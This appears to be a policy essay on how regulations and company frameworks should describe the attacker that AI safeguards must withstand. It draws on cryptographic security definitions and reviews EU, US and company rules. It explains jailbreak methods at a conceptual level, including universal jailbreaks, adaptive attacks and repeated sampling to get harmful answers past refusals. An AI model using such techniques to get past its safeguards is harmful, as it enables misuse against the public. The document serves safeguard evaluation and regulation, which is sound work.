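# How Rules for AI Safeguards Should Specify the Attacker

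## What an adversary specification is, and why AI safeguards need one

An AI safeguard is a measure for stopping people from misusing an AI system. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a nerve agent. Others operate outside the model. An input filter screens each request before it reaches the model, an output filter screens each answer before it reaches the user, and identity checks make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. A *watermark* is a hidden signal in AI-generated text, images or sound that a detector can use to trace where the content came from after it has left the system.

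All of these have attackers. In a *jailbreak*, the attacker is the user, who prompts the model in a way that gets past its safeguards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from prompt injection, where an outsider plants text that turns the system against its user. Someone attacking a watermark alters the content until the detector misses the signal.

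A *universal jailbreak* is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. Davies compares it to a recipe in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Definitions differ on how much it must unblock. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, require it to produce answers as good as unrestricted access would give. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, require only that it work on more than 75% of the requests in one area of misuse, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

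Rules about safeguards, like most product regulation, involve setting a requirement, gathering evidence, deciding pass or fail, and enforcing the decision. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, voluntary guidance from a government testing body, cover every step except enforcement. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists them, documents the evidence that they suffice, plans to reassess them as new jailbreaks appear, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that legislators increasingly build on documents of this kind.

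Every later step depends on how the developer words the requirement. The UK AI Security Institute suggests turning a line from a usage policy into a requirement, for example that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. It adds that naming the threat actors is "valuable", but this is necessary, because nobody can tell whether a safeguard has met the requirement without knowing which attacker it must stop.

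### One filter, three verdicts

In an invented example, a company puts a filter in front of its chatbot and has three groups attack it. The first group copies 500 jailbreak prompts from public forums, and the filter stops all of them. The second group has novices with a day each, and the filter stops most of their attempts. The third group has experts with a month each, and all of them get through.

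If the rule requires only that safeguards be "robust against jailbreaks", the company will cite the first result to show that its filter is robust, and its critics will cite the third to show that it isn't. Both will be reporting the results accurately, and the regulator will have no ground for preferring one over the other, because the rule doesn't specify whose attacks count.

Real measurements of the same defence also differ depending on the attacker. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero. When they fitted the attack to the defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will behave, gives the general rule that a claim about an attack is meaningful only under an explicit description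 of the attacker.

Rules could require every safeguard to hold against the strongest possible attacker. Nasr and colleagues come close to this standard. They deliberately give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, more than how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics chips can break in 24 hours is not secure in the cryptographer's sense. This is the right standard for exposing weak defences.

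The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so none of them would pass a rule that requires a system to withstand any expert attack. Yet some of these systems are much harder to break than others. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Davies gives times for an improvement of about that size, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. A rule that sets how much effort a system must withstand can take this difference into account, while a rule based only on whether an expert can break the system ignores it.

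### The fields

An *adversary specification* is a written statement of the attacker a safeguard must withstand. Filled in for the invented filter, with equally invented figures, it might look like this:

| Field | Copier of public prompts | Novice with a day | Expert with a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Usable answers to a set list of harmful requests | The same | The same |
| Access | Chat window | Chat window | Chat window and programming interface |
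| Knowledge of the defence | None | Whatever the refusals give away | The filter's published design |
| Attack budget | An hour, no money, no skill | A day, $100, no relevant skill | A month, $20,000, professional experience |
| Number of tries | One per prompt | 200 | 50,000 |
| Freedom to adapt | None | May reword after each refusal | May build tools aimed at this filter |

**Goal.** The attacker's goal is often the only field people fill in. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that most earlier surveys sorted attackers by goal alone, and also classifies them by position, knowledge and whether they return for more than one session. Even the goal will be wrong if the list of harmful requests is poor. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten requests that an earlier study had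 filed as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine, so a "successful attack" using either of the last two harms nobody.

**Access.** A chat window gives an attacker the narrowest access. A programming interface lets software send thousands of requests, and may also return the probabilities behind each word of an answer, which help an attacker see whether an attempt is getting closer to working. An attacker has the widest access when they hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that people who download the weights can switch off outside filters and train the refusals away, and that the developer cannot recall the model afterwards. The invented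 filter offers no protection against this attacker, who can run the model without it.

**Knowledge of the defence.** Security engineers since Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 have assumed that the attacker knows how the system works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving a test team full knowledge of the safeguards for another reason: a real attacker might put in much more effort than the team can. The tester can therefore differ from the attacker in both knowledge and time, since two weeks with full knowledge may stand in for six months without it. How much time that knowledge makes up for is a matter of judgement, which the specification should state openly.

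The **attack budget** covers the attacker's money, time, computing power and skill. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They ask that the people who play this novice in a test be more competent, on average, than real attackers of this kind, and be well paid for succeeding. Zhang divides the budget more finely, into technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon, and wants developers to write all this down before they test, as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Otherwise a developer can look at the results first and then choose an attacker that makes them look good.

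The number of tries an attacker gets is easily confused with their freedom to adapt. One attacker may send the same 500 prompts a hundred times without learning anything, while another may send 20 and rethink after each. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, a test of fixed attacks against a fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness against an attacker who knows the defence or can keep revising their attacks.

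### Unforeseen methods and unforeseen attackers

Nobody can foresee how people will attack next year's models, which is a good argument against listing attack methods in an adversary specification. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and counted more than 100 million ways to combine them. They still describe the collection as incomplete.

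It is a much weaker argument against specifying attackers. Nasr and colleagues explain that cryptographers define security against every attacker who stays within some limit on computation, without listing what such an attacker might try. A safeguard rule can do the same. For example, "The filter must hold for a month against two professionals with $20,000 and access to the programming interface" mentions no technique, and it covers techniques not yet invented, provided two professionals could find and use them within those limits.

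An unforeseen attacker is somebody outside those limits. The rule may cover only hobbyists when the actual attacker is a state-backed team. Or the limits may have been right at first but become outdated. For example, a new AI tool might let a novice do in an afternoon what used to take a professional a month, so that many people exceed the limits at once.

Whether a successful attacker was within the specified limits determines who has to act. If the attacker was within them, the safeguard has failed the requirement, even if nobody had thought of the method used, and the developer has to fix the safeguard. If the attacker was outside them, the safeguard may still meet the requirement as written, and the regulator has to decide whether to change the limits.

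### Counting successes

*Attack success rate* can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. These can differ greatly. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the published figure, despite its name, is usually the share of the attacker's goals met, and that researchers often count a goal as met if any one of many attempts succeeded.

Suppose an attack works once in 100 tries, and the tries are independent. The chance that all of 300 tries fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. So the chance of at least one success is

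$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

The same safeguard "fails 1% of the time" and "fails 95% of the time", depending on whether the specification allows one try or 300.

The formula may well underestimate an attacker who learns from each refusal. It can also overstate the danger. Repetition helps when many requests each have a small chance of getting through, but a 1% average could also mean that one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do. In that case, trying each request 300 times achieves no more than trying it once.

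Repeating a harmful request can get a harmful answer from a model that refuses at first. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, without using a jailbreak. The model refused all of them when asked once. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, using the same words every time, half of the requests produced at least one answer that a fairly strict AI judge counted as harmful. A cruder judge, which looked only for stock refusal phrases, counted at least one harmful answer for every request.

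The gap between the two judges can be even wider. For an attack that translates the request, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0% with the phrase-matcher and 2.7% with the stricter judge. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers selected for review merely translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but is of no use to a criminal. A rule that sets a required success rate therefore also needs to state what the percentage is out of, how many tries the attacker gets, and who decides whether a try has worked.

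Safeguards can make repeated tries harder. If the developer closes an account after a few suspicious requests, 300 tries may require dozens of accounts. Clymer and colleagues let testers continue after the point where they would have been banned, and add the time a real attacker would need to regain access to the testers' total. They then plot harmful requests answered against hours spent on evasion. A regulator can set a pass mark more sensibly on this curve than on a bare percentage.

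### The price of strictness

A filter that blocks everything is robust to every attack but useless. A *false positive* is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks or, for a watermark detector, a human-made photograph or essay that it labels as AI-made. Stricter safeguards burden legitimate users with more false positives, and these add up because there are so many legitimate users. If a model gets ten million innocent biology questions a month and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, it turns away 100,000, even if there are very few attackers.

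A rule that requires a safeguard to withstand attack but sets no limit on false positives encourages developers to pass by blocking too much. False positives already concern developers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Five weeks earlier, the model had returned from a June suspension over a jailbreak, as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported.

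### Four ways to write the attacker down

Regulators and developers have four main approaches to choose from, and they can combine them.

- A *resource-bounded adversary* is an attacker whom the rule limits only in access and resources, and who may use any method within those limits.
- A *fixed attack suite* is a set of attacks that the tester chooses beforehand and does not change in response to the system under test.
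- In an *adaptive evaluation*, testers study the defence and change their methods as they go, within a stated budget.
- A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a way to break the system.

The same three questions apply to each approach. First, what must the rule-writers decide, and what must somebody pay for, before the approach yields a verdict? Second, what does a pass prove, and about which attacker? Third, how can a safeguard pass and then fail against the people the rule was meant to stop?

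## What current laws and company policies say about the attacker

Most current rules for AI safeguards specify only one or two things about the attacker, usually their goal and roughly how skilled they are. A European code of practice gives the fullest description, stating how many attackers there are and how much money and time they have. But those figures are for attackers trying to steal the model, and the code gives none for users who jailbreak it.

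### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit weaknesses and change the systems' use, outputs or performance. The article lists types of attack, including corrupting the training data and crafting inputs that make the model err. It doesn't specify the attacker's budget, level of access or number of tries, and it requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity.

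The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also ambiguous. An applicant who hides text in a CV so that the software ranks it first is clearly a third party. A recruiter who jailbreaks the same software has the employer's permission to use it but not to change how it behaves, so a court could decide either way. The article may therefore not cover jailbreaks by a system's own users.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards, which could still define the attacker. Regulators will presume that a company that follows these standards complies with the Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity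 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects the article's legal terms to those of machine-learning research to help with the standards.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, security and the like. The article doesn't specify who must attack the model, for how long or with what access, or what result the model must achieve. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission starting a year later.

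### The EU code of practice

Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with Article 55, though they may choose another method. The code's chapter on safety and security covers misuse and theft in separate commitments.

The code requires safeguards against misuse to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Fine-tuning is further training, which an attacker can use to remove a model's refusals. The developer must also consider how it releases the model. This gives some idea of the attacker's access, because people can fine-tune a model they have downloaded but usually can't through a chat window. The code doesn't define "sufficiently" or describe the attacker's skill, money or time.

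To guard against theft of the model's weights, each developer must write a "Security Goal" naming the attackers that its security measures are meant to stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these external attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company. This definition is specific enough that a tester could hire a matching team, and a developer that lost its weights to a few amateurs couldn't excuse itself by saying that the attackers were unusually strong.

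The drafters probably found thieves easier to describe because security specialists had already sorted them into classes, as RAND, a research institute, did in a report that the code recommends. They also couldn't have reused the same figures for jailbreaks. Davies reports that experts needed about seven hours to jailbreak the harder of two systems, so ten professionals with several months would presumably break every current system. A workable limit for jailbreaks would have to be much lower, and whoever set it would be admitting that stronger attackers will get through. The drafters didn't have to admit this because they wrote "sufficiently robust" instead of setting a limit.

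The code is more specific about testers. They should have qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience, and the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. Testers should also have adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. When measuring what the model can do, they must draw out its abilities at least as well as the "misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario could. But the developer writes that scenario, and the test is easier if the scenario assumes an unskilled attacker.

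Each developer must also report to the AI Office, which oversees these models for the EU, how its safeguards meet the requirement and where they fall short. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the case for releasing the model would no longer hold. A developer could use this part to state the limits of the attacker it assumes, for example by writing that its case holds only until a new tool lets novices do a professional's work. The code does not require that level of precision.

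### American laws and guidance

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One way a model can cause such an incident is by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The act therefore describes the attacker's goal fairly fully, but it is much less specific about who the attackers are, mentioning only "internal or external parties" who might alter or transfer unreleased weights.

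The act's description of the goal also has a gap, because it counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A hacker who jailbreaks a model and directs it step by step is arguably supervising it. If so, the act doesn't treat the attack as a catastrophic risk, however much damage it does.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature responded by aligning the act with California's, so the final version is no more specific about attackers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires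 developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same list of subjects. The act also lets the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, which the department might use to define an attacker without a new law.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, and New York can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. These fines discourage precise promises, because it is easier to show that a precise promise was broken. Suppose one company promises that its filter will hold for a month against two experts, another promises "appropriate" safeguards, and two experts break each filter in a week. The first company has plainly broken its promise, but the second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation in California remains legally unclear.

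SB 53 doesn't prescribe specific standards. The law firm WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) expects that companies will at first look to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), among other sources. NIST's guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1, first came out as a draft in 2024. It recommends that developers profile the people who might misuse a model and what they might do with it. Such a profile could become an adversary specification, but the guidance is voluntary and the developer decides whom to profile.

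President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 on advanced AI provides for a clearinghouse where government agencies handle cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Ten days after the order, the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models because Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users and argued that the jailbreak was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on June 30. The two sides had no agreed test of whether such a jailbreak was serious enough to justify pulling a model, and Anthropic wrote that "governments have no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

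### Company frameworks

The laws mostly leave developers to describe the attacker in their own frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies as of December 2025. Most of the frameworks set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Companies usually describe an attacker in these thresholds.

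- Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A higher threshold concerns "moderately resourced state programs".
- Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who could create a known biological or chemical threat with the model's help. Its higher threshold concerns experts who could develop a dangerous new one.
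- Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and gives no figures.

These phrases describe the person who would benefit from the model's help, but someone else may break the safeguard. A biology student with no talent for jailbreaking can copy a jailbreak from a forum or pay somebody to make one. A developer that tests its filter only against people with the student's skills will miss both routes. A specification would have to describe both people, or state how much the novice can spend on help.

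Anthropic's policy comes closest to describing who might break the safeguard. It calls for red-teaming (attacks by testers) to show that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. The word "consistently" implies more than one try. But Anthropic decides what is realistic, and the same wording could be used by a company that expects a lone amateur or one that expects a funded team.

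The conditions for releasing a model are just as open-ended. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic requires them to reduce risk to "acceptable levels". At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body decides whether the written case for a model's safety is adequate.

The frameworks define more clearly what the model is compared with. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. SB 53 has a similar rule, which excludes information people can already find somewhere "other than a foundation model". With a fixed comparison, a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot gives it too. A fixed comparison also shows how much AI has added in total to what attackers can do. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 rested on comparing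 it with other AI models, which shows only how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do today.

### Why one test gives only a lower bound

OpenAI's framework treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do. Testers work for a few weeks with the methods available at the time. After release, users can spend years on the same model, combine it with new tools and share what they learn. They may get it to do things the testers could not, without any retraining.

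A low score can therefore go out of date. If testers find in March that a model can't help a novice make a weapon, the developer may release it without strong safeguards. If someone finds in September how to get that help from it, the model has been above the threshold all along.

Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. If testers break a filter in seven hours, we know it can be broken in that time, but if they fail, it might hold for a year or a cleverer attacker might break it in ten minutes. The code of practice partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin, which must allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities and for attackers who get around the safeguards. How large the margin should be depends on which attackers the developer expects and what those attackers will have learned since the test.

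### The fields side by side

The table shows how these texts fill in each field of an adversary specification, along with the condition for passing. A dash means the provision leaves the field empty. The company rows cover the lower biological and chemical threshold and the conditions for safeguards described above.

| Text | Attacker | Goal | Access | Attack budget | Knowledge, tries, freedom to adapt | Pass condition |
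|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | "Unauthorised third parties" | Alter the system's use, outputs or performance | – | – | – | "Appropriate" level |
| AI Act, Article 55 | – | Cause a systemic risk | – | – | – | – |
| EU code, misuse | – | Cause a systemic risk | Depends on how the developer releases the model | – | – | "Sufficiently robust" |
| EU code, theft by outsiders | Non-state group | Steal the weights | None beforehand | About ten professionals, several months, up to €1 million | – | Developer's own Security Goal |
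| SB 53 and RAISE Act, misuse | – | Cause mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | – | – | – | – |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, weights | "Internal or external parties" | Alter or transfer the weights | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Make and use a weapon | "Realistic" | "Realistic" | More than one try implied | "Acceptable" risk |
| OpenAI | "Novice" | Create a known threat | – | Basic technical background | – | Risk "sufficiently" reduced |
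| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Cause harm on a severe scale | – | "Low to medium" | – | Safety case judged adequate |

Almost none of the laws and policies in the table specify what the attacker knows, how many tries they get, or how freely they can adapt. The number of tries alone can raise a safeguard's failure rate from 1% to 95%, so under any of these texts a developer could report 1% while its critics report 95%.

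### The argument over "state of the art"

Several of these texts rely on open-ended terms such as "appropriate" or "state of the art". The code of practice defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

The main argument for such wording is that it stays current without an amendment. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed the final version nine months later, in March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute tested two models released six months apart, and the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. If the bill had required the first model's level of protection, the requirement would have been far too low by the time the bill was final.

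Open wording also leaves technical choices to people who understand them. The code recognises that a developer may find a better or cheaper way to achieve the same safety, and a rule that prescribed one method would discourage developers from looking for others. Microsoft's framework, as quoted by METR, gives a similar reason for preferring qualitative thresholds, which is that they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of these risks is still developing.

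The argument against a state-of-the-art standard is that a company can't tell in advance whether it complies, and a regulator may be unable to show afterwards that it didn't. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%, but a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Any of these three scores could be taken as the state of the art. The code's definition fits 54% best, though no company has reached it. The scores depend partly on the scorers' judgement, and they cover risk management as a whole rather than resistance to jailbreaks in particular. But a regulator would have the same difficulty with jailbreaks alone.

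Safeguards raise a further problem because attack and defence each have a state of the art, and the attackers are ahead. The UK institute has jailbroken every system it has tested, so a developer could have the best filter available and still fail against the best attack available. A rule that requires state-of-the-art testing ensures that the developer finds this out, but doesn't settle whether the developer may then release the model.

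A standard based on what other companies do can also weaken. Some frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry lower its standards. Some also have "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer may consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed something potentially unsafe. At a July 2026 meeting with the code's signatories, the AI Office insisted that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

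Open wording works better for methods of attack than for the attacker's money, time, access and number of tries. Those also need updating, but somebody has to set them before any test can begin, and the developer will do so if the rule doesn't. A rule can require testers to use state-of-the-art methods within a fixed budget. The code of practice already comes close to this for theft, since it sets a budget for the thieves and leaves their methods open. For jailbreaks, the figures could go into the EU's technical standards or New York's departmental rules, which officials can revise without passing a new law.

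## Bounding the attacker by resources, as cryptography does

Cryptographers define security against an attacker who has limited resources, such as computing time and queries to the system, but may use any method. Rules for AI safeguards can use the same kind of definition, but not the proofs that usually come with it.

### The enemy knows the system

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A cipher's design will probably leak, because it sits in thousands of devices and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Replacing the design takes years, whereas the owner of a leaked key can pick another in seconds, because a key is only a random number.

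An AI filter has no key. Its developer can hide the design, the training data and the threshold for blocking, but every refusal gives an attacker a little information about them. Once the filter's weak spots are public, the developer has to train a new filter, which may well share some of them. A rule that assumes a fully informed attacker therefore requires more of a filter than Kerckhoffs required of a cipher, because it leaves the developer nothing to keep secret.

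### A security game

Cryptographers define "secure" by means of a game between an attacker and a referee. A standard one for encryption has the name *indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack*, and it goes like this:

1. The referee picks a secret key at random.
2. The attacker sends the referee any messages they like and gets each one back encrypted.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, for example "sell" and "hold".
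4. The referee tosses a coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it and hands over the result.
5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, even of "sell" and "hold", and then guesses which message the referee picked.

Someone who guesses blindly wins half the time. The attacker's *advantage* measures how much better they do than that:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) = \bigl|\,2\Pr[A \text{ guesses right}] - 1\,\bigr|$$

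Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, being right three times in four gives 0.5, and being right every time gives 1. (Some textbooks use half this figure.) An encryption scheme is then *(t, q, ε)-secure* if

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every attacker } A \text{ who runs for at most } t \text{ and asks for at most } q \text{ encryptions.}$$

Because the definition has to hold "for every attacker", it covers attacks without anyone having to list them. Suppose a scheme always turns the same message into the same encrypted text. In step 5 the attacker asks for "sell" again, compares the result with what the referee handed over, and wins every time. So a scheme can pass only if it mixes something new into each encryption. ECB, an old way of using block ciphers, fails because it encrypts identical blocks of text identically. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms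 and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024), a NIST draft, no longer allows ECB for encrypting secret data.

The game fills in every field of an adversary specification:

| Field | In the game |
|---|---|
| Goal | Tell which of two messages the referee encrypted |
| Access | Encryptions of any message |
| Knowledge of the defence | Everything except the key |
| Attack budget | Running time *t* |
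| Number of tries | *q* requests for encryption |
| Freedom to adapt | Complete |
| Pass condition | Advantage no greater than *ε* |

The goal is deliberately modest. An attacker who could read whole messages or recover the key could also tell "sell" from "hold", so a scheme that prevents this small success also prevents the larger ones. Cryptographers therefore don't have to list what attackers might want.

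### What a proof gives, and what it assumes

Because no tester could try every attacker, cryptographers use a *reduction*, a proof that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve another problem that people believe to be hard.

In one simple scheme for encrypting short messages, the sender draws a random 128-bit number and uses a secret key to put it through a block cipher (an algorithm, usually AES, that scrambles fixed-size blocks of data). The sender adds the output to the message as a mask, then sends the masked message and the random number. A recipient with the key can recompute the mask and remove it.

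Now imagine replacing the cipher with a huge table of truly random numbers. The mask would be pure noise, and the attacker could only guess, unless the referee happened to draw a random number that had already come up. After *q* requests the chance of that is at most *q*/2¹²⁸. If some attacker did much better against the real cipher than against the table, anybody could use that attacker as a tool for telling the two apart, by running the game and watching whether the attacker won. If *δ* is the most that anyone with about the same resources can gain at telling the cipher from the table, then

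$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) \le \frac{q}{2^{128}} + 2\delta.$$

For a trillion requests, the first term is about 3 in 10²⁷. The rest depends on *δ*. The claim that *δ* is small is the *hardness assumption*, which the proof does not establish. The reduction replaces endless possible attacks on the scheme with one question about one cipher, which many cryptographers can work on. They believe that *δ* is small for AES because a quarter of a century of attempts to show otherwise has failed.

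Beliefs of this kind can be wrong. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had been there all along. According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newest standards. But a proof that relied on a failed assumption would no longer guarantee security, even though it would still be correct as mathematics. The description of the attacker would still be sound, since *t* and *q* would still be reasonable limits, but people would have underestimated what an attacker could do within them.

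### Why cryptographers need not know who is attacking

Suppose an attacker can try 10¹⁸ keys a second, and has no better method than trying them all. Searching every 128-bit key would take

$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{18} \text{ per second}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{20} \text{ seconds} \approx 10^{13} \text{ years},$$

which is several hundred times the age of the universe. In a single year, the attacker's chance of hitting the right key is about 1 in 10¹³.

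An attacker with ten times the money can try ten times as many keys in the same time. That removes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, of the 128 bits of security and still leaves 10¹² years of work. With a million times the money, the attacker would still need ten million years. A rule-writer can therefore underestimate the attacker's budget by a factor of a million and the cipher will still be secure, which is why cryptographers need to say so little about who the attacker is.

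The margin also takes little extra computation. Moving AES from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key adds roughly 40% more computation per block but squares the number of keys the attacker has to search.

### How NIST grades and retires algorithms

NIST turns these bounds into rules that US agencies can follow. It has long graded algorithms by *security strength*, where a strength of *s* bits means that breaking the algorithm takes about 2ˢ operations. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) lists strengths of 112, 128, 192 and 256 bits. Some algorithms need much longer keys than others to gain the same margin. RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, needs a 3,072-bit key for a strength of 128 bits and a 15,360-bit key for 256.

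Barker and Barker's draft also reports doubts about using a single number for such different algorithms, because methods of factoring have improved and a quantum computer would speed up some attacks far more than others. The draft therefore adds five categories, which NIST first used when it asked for designs that could withstand quantum computers. An algorithm in the lowest category is secure against an attacker "presumed to lack the resources" to search all the keys of a 128-bit cipher. NIST defines the attacker by a task the attacker can't perform, so it doesn't need to estimate anyone's budget. RSA doesn't reach even the lowest category at any key length, because a quantum computer could break it with far less effort.

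These grades are upper limits. They assume that people generate and handle keys properly, and Barker and Barker write that people often don't. A system is also only as strong as its weakest algorithm, so a 256-bit key sent under 128-bit encryption gives 128 bits of security.

An algorithm doesn't keep its approval for ever. Barker and Roginsky define four statuses:

- *Acceptable* algorithms are approved for use.
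- *Deprecated* algorithms carry some risk, and the owner of the data has to decide whether to accept it.
- *Disallowed* algorithms may no longer protect new data.
- *Legacy use* means that people may still read old data with the algorithm, but should treat it as if nothing had protected it.

Their draft lists Triple DES, a cipher from the last century, as already disallowed for encryption. The federal minimum is now 112 bits and rises to 128 bits for block ciphers and hash functions on January 1, 2031. The draft would have deprecated only the shorter keys for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030. The final timetable of October 2026 is stricter. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST now deprecates these algorithms after 2030 at every approved key size, and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST will disallow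 them after 2035.

Events can make a timetable out of date. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that after AI companies disclosed their discoveries, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

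Cryptographers have to plan far ahead because attackers can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. Barker and Barker give the example of an algorithm expected to be safe until the end of 2050, which should not be used after 2040 for data that must stay secret for ten years. A chatbot's filter is easier to manage because the developer can replace it overnight for all later requests. But a developer can't recall downloaded model weights or put a better watermark in images already in circulation. For these, as for encrypted messages, a rule has to consider attackers who appear years after release.

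### What doesn't carry over to AI safeguards

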